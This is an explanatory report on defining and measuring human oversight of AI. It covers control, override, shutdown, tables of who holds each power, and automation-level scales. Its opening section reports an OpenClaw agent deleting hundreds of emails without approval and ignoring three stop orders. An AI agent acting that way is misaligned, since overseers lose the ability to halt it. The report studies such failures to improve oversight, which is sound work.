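# Defining and measuring human oversight of AI as control shifts over time

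## What oversight, control, override and shutdown mean

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system and stepping in when it does harm or is about to. Companies that run AI systems promise it to their customers, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The terms used to describe it, such as control, override, shutdown and "human in the loop", are loosely defined, so two organisations can both report that a person is in charge of a system and mean quite different things. This matters most with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions towards a goal, often many in a row. An agent that sends payments or deletes files can do a great deal before a person next checks on it.

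A person can be in charge of an AI agent and still be unable to stop it by telling it to. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting messages anyway. From her phone, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03. It kept deleting. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and could stop it only by killing all its processes there, as IBTimes UK reported in *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

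Yue said the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses the record of its conversation to save room, and that the agent lost her approval rule in the process. That explains why the agent started without permission, but not why her three orders had no effect. Yue had written the rule, was watching, and saw the problem within about a minute, and nobody disputed her right to stop the agent. But for those few minutes, she had no way to give an order that would change what it did.

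### Six terms

The table gives each term one meaning. Its examples are about a fictional insurer whose AI agent reads incoming claims and pays or refuses them.

| Term | Meaning | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Setting or changing what a system does, before or while it acts | An engineer caps the amount the agent may pay |
| Oversight | Watching a system and its results in order to find and limit harm, by intervening at the time or by correcting it afterwards | A supervisor follows the day's decisions and reopens a wrong refusal |
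| Intervention | Any human act that changes the course of a running system | The supervisor pauses the queue |
| Override | An intervention that replaces the AI's decision with a person's | The supervisor turns a refusal into a payment before it takes effect |
| Shutdown | Ending a system's operation, with its scope stated: one task, one copy or every copy | The IT department ends the agent on every server |
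| Handover | The transfer of a task from the AI to a person, or back | The agent passes a disputed claim to a claims handler |

Pausing the queue is an intervention but not an override, because the agent's decisions still stand when the queue resumes. The term "shutdown" needs a stated scope, because it can suggest that every copy of the agent has stopped. Yue ended one copy on one machine. If an insurer did the same on one of several servers, the agent would keep paying claims on the others.

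The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) divides handover into two steps. The first is disengagement, in which one controller releases the system's control points, meaning any parts of the interface where somebody can apply a control, such as a switch. The second is engagement, in which another controller takes them over. Nothing guarantees that engagement follows disengagement, so an agent can release a claim that no person has taken over.

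The same specification sets two conditions for a controllable system. It must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Yue's agent met the first condition, since its commands scrolled past in the chat, but it failed the second for the messages she sent from her phone. ISO/IEC uses the term "out of control state" for an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. It treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

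### Where control ends and oversight begins

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether control and oversight are different things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared definitions of "loss of control" and found the same disagreement among them, with some referring to control and others to oversight.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight by when each happens and at what level. They use "control" for operational measures that aim to prevent failures before or while the system runs, such as a limit in the code or a requirement that a person approve each step. Oversight aims to detect and repair failures, or to give people a reason to avoid future ones. It happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, through audits, appeals, liability rules and incident reports.

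Oversight therefore can't prevent anything by itself. In anomaly detection, one of their examples, an alarm alerts a person to an odd pattern, but the person can avert the harm only if some control is available. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release, likewise protects nobody until somebody changes the system in response to the findings. So if the insurer lists its monitoring team as a safeguard against wrong payments, it should be able to name the control that the team would use.

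The boundary between oversight and control is blurry, however. Manheim and Homewood class real-time monitoring as "active oversight", and they concede that the boundary depends on how one defines the system. For example, a human inspector may reject bad parts at the end of an automated production line. With the same physical setup, the inspector oversees production after the fact if the line and the inspector count as two systems, but is a control inside the system if they count as one. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management, and ask that it state plainly how the supervision works and what it is for.

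*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight therefore includes intervening in real time. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is exercising oversight, and so is a developer who notices over many patients that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it.

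The Dagstuhl definition also measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or rely on it appropriately enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

From here on, this report uses "control" with the timing that Manheim and Homewood give it, and "oversight" in the wider sense of the Dagstuhl definition. The two overlap when, for example, a supervisor blocks a payment before it leaves, which is both control and oversight. An engineer who sets the payment cap and never looks at the results is exercising only control, and an auditor who reads closed files but may not change anything is doing only oversight. The overlap is arguably a drawback worth accepting, because people who stop a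 system while it is acting would consider that to be overseeing it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition is useful because it covers cases where people lose control even though every AI system obeys its operator. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, for example, have lost some control over justice, although no AI has gained any. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Yue, for instance, lost control of an agent but not of her computer.

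The narrower sense is easier to test and closer to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". But a company can score well on a narrow measure even when it no longer gets what it wants from the system it controls.

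### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for a person's role in an AI system are in, on and out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives their usual meanings. With a human in the loop, the system acts only with a person's approval, which suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them. A human on the loop receives status updates and guides an agent that acts independently, which suits cases where people are too slow or don't need to approve everything. With the human out of the loop, the agent acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. This may be necessary where regular communication is impossible.

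*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" causally rather than spatially. A person is in the loop if no decision can be made without them, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can redirect it. The difference shows when the person does nothing. If the insurer's agent pays only after a supervisor clicks "approve", nobody is paid while the supervisor is at lunch. If it pays after a short delay unless the supervisor objects, everybody is paid, even though the supervisor's screen might look nearly the same. On level scales, which rank ways of dividing work between person and machine, this change is just one more step.

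One person can have several oversight roles in one system, and a single label for the system would then be wrong about at least one of them. In Baum and Laux's example, a car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change (in the loop) but picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop). Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, though the driver may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand.

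Even an accurate label describes only a person's position. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every claim without reading it is in the loop, since no payment leaves without that click, but Baum and Laux say such a clerk is not an overseer. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Yue's position changed during the incident, though nobody decided to change it. Her approval rule put her in the loop. When that rule was lost, she was left on the loop, and the only working switch was on another machine.

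Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "in the loop" is itself misleading because it has two meanings. A colleague kept in the loop is informed but not expected to act, whereas an engineer's control loop sends instructions back to the machine. A dashboard keeps a person informed, but someone reading the product brochure may well assume that the person also controls the system. They call using the phrase to reassure people "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

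Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is strong evidence that adding a person does not automatically improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether a person can stop a system, since someone who adds nothing to routine accuracy may still be able to halt a runaway process.

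### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective human oversight, each necessary and together sufficient.

**Causal power** means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The person lacks it when the stop button doesn't work, or when an organisation disregards their objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An override that is available for only a split second is hardly better, and Yue's phone is another example of a control without causal power.

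**Epistemic access** is knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. A claims supervisor who sees an amount and a green tick, but none of the documents, doesn't have it. Too little time can also prevent it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had twenty minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or under fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to gather design ideas and did not measure how many errors participants missed, but fifteen seconds seems too short to check a doubtful answer.

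**Self-control** is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion, alcohol or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. In that case, whoever designed the job is at fault.

**Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, may satisfy the other three conditions. An employee may also let a wrong decision stand for a more ordinary reason, such as having to write a report after each override and not being able to think of a good justification.

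Yue seems to have met three of the conditions throughout and the first only once she reached the Mac mini. The conditions can therefore be used to identify which part of oversight failed, which the term "on the loop" is too broad to do. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, without specifying how much of each condition is enough, because the requirements differ between a factory robot and an admissions tool.

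The four conditions also differ from the Dagstuhl yardstick of reduced harm because they concern what a person is able and willing to do, not what happened. A year without incidents at the insurer might mean that supervisors were alert, or that the agent made no serious mistakes while nobody was looking. Where serious harm is rare, an assessor will learn more from checking the conditions than from waiting for harm to occur.

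### Minutes and months

Control over a system shifts on two timescales. The fast one covers handovers, veto windows and emergency stops, where control depends on whether a person can understand and act before the harm is done. Manheim and Homewood call failure to do so a speed mismatch. In Yue's case, the mismatch lasted three minutes and involved a run through the house.

The slow shift is harder to see because no single event marks it. Yue gave her agent access to her real inbox only after it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks, as The Daily Star reported in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older picture of losing control, in which a capable system crosses a threshold, with one in which the loss builds up through drift, dependency and the displacement of people.

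At the insurer, each step in this change might seem sensible at the time. Claims handlers read every file at first. After some months with few errors, they read the agent's summaries instead, and later the company doesn't replace handlers who leave. The stop button still works and nobody has lost formal authority, but fewer people can tell when to press it. Those who remain may also have started to judge claims the way the system does. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose long work with an AI warning system has changed their sense of which patients are in danger, so that even a decision to override the system draws on how it assesses risk.

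A test on one timescale can miss problems on the other. If Yue had practised stopping the agent from her phone, on an inbox of realistic size, she might well have found the fault before it did any harm. The same drill at the insurer would go smoothly every time, because the supervisor would press the button on cue, but it would not reveal that the supervisor could no longer tell which claims were wrong.

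## Listing who holds each power over the system

Measuring human control over an AI system should start with a list of the powers people have over it and who holds each one. The statement "a person oversees the agent" is too general to test. Summer Yue, for instance, could stop her agent only from the computer that hosted it, and a list made beforehand might have shown her that.

For most systems, the list needs only seven powers: setting the goal, approving, interrupting, correcting, taking over, stopping and restarting. Interrupting pauses work that can later resume, while stopping shuts the system down. Correcting includes both overriding a decision before it takes effect and repairing it afterwards, such as by paying a claim that the agent wrongly refused. Restarting is included because whoever does it also judges whether the fault is gone. Some servers restart a crashed program automatically,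 in which case nobody makes that judgment.

For each power, the assessor records who holds it, what that person can see when deciding whether to use it, how fast it works, and what happens if nobody acts.

### The claims agent in month 1 and month 12

The invented insurer receives 1,000 claims a week. Its agent recommends paying half of them and refusing the rest, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. These figures stay the same all year, so any difference between the two months comes from how people and the agent divide the work.

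In month 1, reviewers read every claim. They spend 6 minutes on each, or 100 hours a week, and change 50 recommendations. Thirty of those changes correct an error, and 20 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

| Power | Who holds it | What they see | How fast it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Head of claims, through an engineer | Weekly totals, complaints | Days | The old rules stay in force |
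| Approve | Reviewers, for all 1,000 claims | The whole file and the recommendation | 6 minutes a claim | The claim waits |
| Interrupt | Supervisor | The queue | Untested | Recommendations keep coming, but none takes effect |
| Correct | Reviewers, before the decision takes effect | The whole file | Within the same 6 minutes | The claim waits |
| Take over | Reviewers | The whole file | At once, since they already read every claim | The claim waits |
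| Stop | IT department, on every server | Server status | Untested | Recommendations keep coming, but none takes effect |
| Restart | IT department | Server status | Untested | Reviewers work without recommendations |

By month 12, the agent settles 900 claims a week alone, working round the clock, and sends 100 to the reviewers. They spend 20 minutes on each, or about 33 hours a week. Those 100 claims account for 40% of the money and 20 of the 50 errors. The reviewers change 20 recommendations, correcting 15 errors and introducing 5 new ones.

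| Power | Who holds it | What they see | How fast it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Head of claims, through an engineer | Weekly totals, complaints | Days | The agent applies the old rules to 900 claims a week |
| Approve | Reviewers for 100 claims, nobody for 900 | The whole file, for the 100 | 20 minutes a claim | 100 claims wait and 900 decisions take effect |
| Interrupt | Supervisor, when on duty | Running totals, not files | Untested | The agent keeps settling claims |
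| Correct | Reviewers for the 100; for the rest, staff who handle complaints | The whole file, once somebody opens it | 20 minutes, or weeks after a complaint | The 100 wait; among the rest, wrong decisions stand |
| Take over | Reviewers, in name | The files of the 100 | Slowly, for lack of staff | The agent keeps the work |
| Stop | IT department, on every server | Server status | Untested | The agent keeps settling claims |
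| Restart | IT department | Server status, not whether the fault is gone | Untested | Claims pile up |

The names in the second column hardly change between the two months, but the entries in the last column do. A reviewer who does nothing delays a claim in month 1, but in month 12 lets 900 decisions through, 30 of them wrong. Some of the people the agent wrongly refuses will complain, but those it wrongly pays probably won't, so the insurer may never hear about the mistaken payments.

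Two other powers on the list are weaker than they look. If claims arrive evenly and the only supervisor works 40 hours a week, the agent settles nearly 700 of its 900 claims when nobody is there to pause it. If the insurer has kept only enough reviewers for the month 12 workload, they could read about 333 claims a week at the old pace, a third of what they would have to take over.

### Where the system ends

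The entries also depend on what the assessor counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human inspector. If the system is the line alone, nobody in it can correct a bad part, and every bad part counts as a failure. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector holds the power to correct, and only the bad parts that get past inspection count as failures.

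At the insurer in month 1, the agent alone gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong. The agent and its reviewers together get 40 wrong, because the reviewers correct 30 errors and introduce 20 new ones. The second figure reflects the decisions claimants actually receive, though a company that sells the agent might reasonably quote the first.

A narrow boundary can also hide a change over time. An assessor who drew it around the agent alone would find nothing new in month 12, since the agent makes the same 50 errors, and would miss the important change, which was in the reviewers. Manheim and Homewood argue that if something outside a system controls its output, the assessor should evaluate control over the two together, and that is the safer choice for a table of powers.

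A wide boundary also includes people who aren't usually thought of as overseers. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who could take the wheel if rain blinds its sensors. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, nobody in it can take over. Similarly, a car that pulls over and waits for instructions needs someone there to notice, and there may be no one if it carries only parcels. An assessor should therefore redo the table whenever the use changes, even if the software stays the same.

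The same applies to people who can change what the system does in another way. A language model may refuse certain requests only because of its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a user who reaches the model directly with a different prompt bypasses that control. At the insurer, anyone who can edit the agent's instructions shares the power to set its goal, whatever their job title.

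### What to count

Coverage is the share of the AI's decisions that a person sees before they take effect. At the insurer, it falls from 100% in month 1 to 10% in month 12. The reviewers' working time falls less, from 100 hours to about 33, because they spend longer on each claim. The claims they still see account for 40% of the money. All three figures are correct, so a manager could reassure the board by reporting only the most favorable one.

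Counting by function can hide the change completely. Level scales often split a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. People at the insurer take part in deciding in both months, so a yes-or-no entry for that function stays "yes" even though 900 claims a week bypass them.

An action is a smaller unit than a decision. To settle one claim, the agent may open several documents, look up the policy, send a payment and write a letter. If a person has to approve only the payment, that person sees every decision but few actions. That may be enough for claims, where the harm would come from the payment, but not for an agent that could delete a file before it reaches a decision.

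Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how people use the company's Claude models as agents, and its results depend heavily on the unit measured. One part counted tool calls, which are single uses of a tool by an agent, such as running some code. Of nearly a million calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Another part measured turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Someone who read only the median would wrongly conclude that users are never away from the agent for long.

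The 73% is a proportion of tool calls, not of agents. Anthropic notes that sampling by tool call gives too much weight to deployments with many steps. An agent that edits files 200 times counts 100 times as much as one that books a restaurant in two steps. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons. They may have missed people who review the work later, in a customer's own system.

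The assessment also depends on which power the assessor counts. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without approval but interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic thinks these users had changed how they supervised, but a count of approvals alone would suggest that they had stopped. Similarly, The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI's code after it is generated, so people may still approve all of the new code even though they write only a quarter of it.

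The decision is usually the best unit for approving and correcting, because decisions are what help or harm claimants. Minutes are a suitable unit for interrupting and stopping, because the agent keeps acting until someone interrupts or stops it.

### The Dagstuhl layers and template

A table of powers leaves out most of the organisation around the people it names. The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed after the Dagstuhl seminar includes that organisation. The framework has a task layer, where the work gets done, and an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and intervene in it. Each layer consists of a task, technology, people and an organisation. People are optional in the task layer, because an AI system may do the whole job. The oversight layer requires all of these components except technology.

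One person can work in both layers. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool is working in the task layer, and when they override the tool's finding, they are also working in the oversight layer.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds. In real-time oversight, people halt or change single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look at many outputs together and then change the AI system, the staff's training or the way staff work. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In month 1, the insurer's reviewers give every claim real-time oversight. In month 12, the supervisor's pause is the only real-time oversight for 900 of the claims. Systemic and compliance oversight depend on whether the insurer has assigned anyone to look for patterns in the agent's decisions and check that the decisions are lawful.

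The group also wrote a template for documenting all this. Users describe the task layer, then each relevant kind of oversight, including the overseers' skills, authority and responsibilities, and how their tools can fail. Users then describe how the overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

One of the four domains to which Gaube and colleagues applied the template is hiring. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, and an AI system transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. Three parties oversee the system:

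- A hiring manager gets warnings about poor sound and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.
- A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and can stop the scoring.
- Compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment, and can also stop the scoring.

Filling in the template revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers. Gaube and colleagues don't explain how, but it could happen with the power to stop the scoring. The technician and the compliance officers both hold this power and may use it at their own discretion, so each could wait for the other to act. Anyone who finds two names in one cell of a table of powers should ask which of them has to act.

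The evidence for the template is modest. Teams of the paper's own authors filled it in, which shows that experts can use it and may notice problems as they do, but not that organisations using it do less harm. The template also has no separate entry for who may restart a system or what happens if nobody acts, so it works best alongside the table.

Manheim and Homewood offer a shorter form, with one entry for each method of control or oversight. Each entry covers the risk, the people involved, the conditions under which the method works, how it can fail, and when somebody will review it. For the supervisor's pause at the insurer, the conditions would include a supervisor on duty who can tell that something is wrong. That condition may not be met in month 12, because the supervisor sees totals, and 30 wrong decisions among 900 may not change them much.

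### Powers that exist only on paper

A company can name a holder for every power over a system even when the holders can't use those powers in practice. Lawsuits against the US health insurer Cigna describe an alleged example. According to the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), Cigna used an algorithm called PxDx to pick out treatments that didn't match preset criteria, and its doctors then rejected the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. The complaint alleges that they refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours, which is as long as the invented insurer's reviewers spend on 1,000 claims in month 1. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20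 hours at the same rate.

Cigna disputes this account. In its motion to dismiss, it called the news investigation behind the lawsuits "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs misunderstood how and when it uses PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports. A federal court in California let the class action proceed in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). That ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

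If these accounts are true, an assessor who recorded only who held each power would have listed a doctor as approving every refusal. The next two columns, which record what the doctor saw and how long the decision took, would show that this oversight was weak, because the doctor saw no file and took about a second. Manheim and Homewood describe such systems as including people "to check a box", without being built to respect their judgment.

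Other powers fail because the drawbacks of using them are too great. Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions for effective oversight by also asking whether an intervention is feasible, which depends partly on its effort, cost and risk. The insurer's supervisor has the authority to pause the agent, but a pause delays every claim, including honest ones. A supervisor who only suspects a problem may well wait if it is a busy time.

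The simplest check is to look for evidence that somebody has used the power. The reviewers' changes show that they can correct claims. If nobody has paused the agent, the entry for the power to pause it is a guess until somebody runs a timed drill.

Interviews with the listed holders can also help show whether their powers are real. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. An overseer who reports knowing little or having little influence may hold a power in name only, and could still be blamed when something goes wrong. A confident answer is weaker evidence, because someone who has never tried a faulty stop button will probably assume it works.

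## Classifying the division of control by levels

A table of powers can fill a page for a single system, so people who compare many systems usually prefer a level scale, which gives each system one label. Such scales began in manufacturing, where a 1958 scale had 17 levels, from work by hand to machines that anticipate the next action. Braun, Flad and Hohmann compare 14 scales in *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, and the shortest has three levels.

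To place a system on a scale, an assessor chooses one kind of decision, under stated conditions, and looks for the level whose definition matches who does what. Most of the information needed is in the table of powers. Its last column, which shows what happens if nobody acts, is especially useful because neighbouring levels often differ on that point.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The table condenses the list of levels in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024).

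| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has otherwise done alone |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Also suggests an option, which the person can ignore |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
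| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

Approval becomes a veto between Levels 5 and 6, where the person moves from in the loop to on the loop. At Level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person objects in time. The definition doesn't specify how much time is "plenty". The insurer could give its reviewers ten seconds or ten days and call either Level 6, so an assessor should record the length of the veto window next to the level and compare it with the time the work takes. If the agent released claims in batches of 50 and allowed an hour for objections, one reviewer who takes 6 minutes per claim could read only ten of them.

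Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. None of the ten levels covers shutting the system down, since "stop" at Level 6 refers to a single action. Two Level 10 systems would therefore get the same label even if one had a well-tested off switch and the other had none.

According to Tsamados and colleagues, Sheridan later described the scale as a rudimentary idea for thinking about machine behaviour and human roles, not as a guideline. They add that no proper guidance exists on adapting it to different contexts, although organisations including the US Army have used it.

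### Rating four functions separately

Assigning a single level to a whole system hides differences between the parts of a task. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four functions separately instead: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automated.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers still approved every claim but read the agent's summaries instead of the files. The agent would remain at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it would still need approval, but rating the four functions separately would show the change.

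| Function | Reviewer reads the file | Reviewer reads the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Agent and reviewer | Agent |
| Analysing it | Agent and reviewer | Mostly the agent |
| Deciding | Reviewer, after a recommendation | Reviewer, after a recommendation |
| Acting | Agent, once the reviewer approves | Agent, once the reviewer approves |

A reviewer in the right-hand column has the same authority as before but can't notice when the agent leaves a document out of its summary. The reviewer has kept causal power but lost much of the epistemic access, in Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight.

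The four-function model's weakness is that it has no rule for assigning ratings. Braun and colleagues call the model a useful theoretical concept but say it remains unclear how to assign a level to a particular system. An assessor is probably safer writing a few words in each cell than a number. The assessor should also fill in a separate table for each group of decisions, because the insurer's reviewers see only some of the claims in month 12.

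### Who takes over a car

The driving automation levels in SAE International's *J3016* (2021) have the most practical influence. SAE, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, published the current edition in April 2021. ISO publishes a technically equivalent document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, and lists it as due for revision.

J3016 covers the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, controlling speed and responding to other traffic, but not choosing a destination. The person who takes over does so when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, such as a particular type of road.

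| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over | If the user asks the system to disengage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | It does so at once |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | It does so at once |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A user who is ready to drive | It does so at once |
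| 4: High | System | System | System | It may delay |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | It may delay |

At Levels 4 and 5, the system handles its own failures, but a Level 4 system works only under certain conditions, while a Level 5 system works wherever a human could drive.

At Level 3, the user doesn't have to watch the road but must respond to requests to take over and to obvious vehicle failures. The system must make its request in a "timely" way and then disengage after "an appropriate time". The definitions don't specify either time in seconds, so someone who knows only that a car is Level 3 can't tell how long its user has to react.

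The last column shows that the user has less power to override the system as its level rises. At Levels 4 and 5, a person who wants to drive can ask the system to disengage, but it may wait until it has reached a safe state or somebody is already driving. This can protect people, since handing a moving car to an unprepared passenger could be worse than leaving the system in charge a little longer. Because of the possible delay, an assessor can't assume that a switch labelled "manual" works immediately.

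A J3016 level describes a design and the instructions that come with it. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International notes that observation alone cannot provide the information needed to do so. The roles likewise describe what people are supposed to do under that design. The *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* explains that a driver who neglects the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. The level therefore identifies who should take over, but a test is needed to show whether that person can.

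Each level also applies to a feature, not a vehicle. A car might have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, so the level in use depends on which feature is engaged.

### Scales for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role that the user plays:

- **L1, operator:** The user plans and leads the work. The agent helps on request and carries out none of its own suggestions without approval.
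- **L2, collaborator:** Both plan and do the work. The user can edit what the agent produces and take over at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no direct way to take over.
- **L4, approver:** The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, lacks something such as a password, or needs sign-off for a consequential action.
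- **L5, observer:** The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

On this scale, Summer Yue went from approver (L4) to observer (L5) when her agent lost her approval rule.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended. Feng and colleagues also define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which could be another AI agent. An agent can therefore be labelled L4 without any person approving its actions, so an assessor has to ask who the approver is.

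Feng and colleagues propose assigning levels by experiment, using an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help from a user, and rates it L5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it falls short, a user starts approving and rejecting its actions, as at L4, and gets more involved each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help the agent needed determines its level.

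The level assigned can depend heavily on the threshold. The insurer's agent is right about 950 of 1,000 claims, so if the evaluator tested its recommendations with a 95% threshold, the agent would be L5. With a 96% threshold, it would be L4, because it would need the month 1 reviewers, who raise the number of correct decisions to 960 by approving and rejecting recommendations. The procedure therefore partly measures accuracy, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that autonomy and capability are separate. It also doesn't test whether the user could stop the agent.

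The Human Agency Scale of Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, runs in the opposite direction. At H1 the AI agent handles a task alone, at H3 the agent and a person are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. The researchers asked 1,500 US workers across 104 occupations how much collaboration with an AI system their tasks would need, and 52 AI experts rated what was feasible. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 45.2% of the occupations.

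These ratings describe how much human involvement a task needs, so an assessor can't use them to determine what powers anyone has. Handling claims is the same task in months 1 and 12, and a reviewer might well give it the same rating both times. The scale can still help an assessor find mismatches. If experienced reviewers rated difficult injury claims H4 and the agent was settling them alone, the insurer would have good reason to investigate.

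Newer work mostly builds on these scales. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, using four kinds of authority, and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which assigns risk tiers to agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. However, its summary of L5 lets the user "only" monitor the agent and leaves out the emergency off-switch. A company using this summary could build an agent without an off-switch and believe it met the definition of L5.

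The same role name can also refer to the AI on one scale and the user on another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out the five user roles from Feng and colleagues together with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. The consultant is the AI at Level 2 of the Morris scale but the user at L3 of the Feng scale. Anyone who reports a level should name the scale, because a number by itself is even less informative than a role name. A 5 can mean that a person must approve each action (Sheridan and Verplank), that a car never needs a driver (SAE), that the user may only watch or switch off the AI (Feng and colleagues), or that the AI needs constant human help (Shao and colleagues).

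The next table compares how the definitions on each scale deal with approval, override and shutdown.

| Scale | Approval | Override | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Required at Level 5 | The person can choose differently up to Level 5 and stop an action at Level 6; not covered from Level 7 | Not covered |
| Four functions | Part of the rating for deciding | Part of the ratings for deciding and acting | No separate rating |
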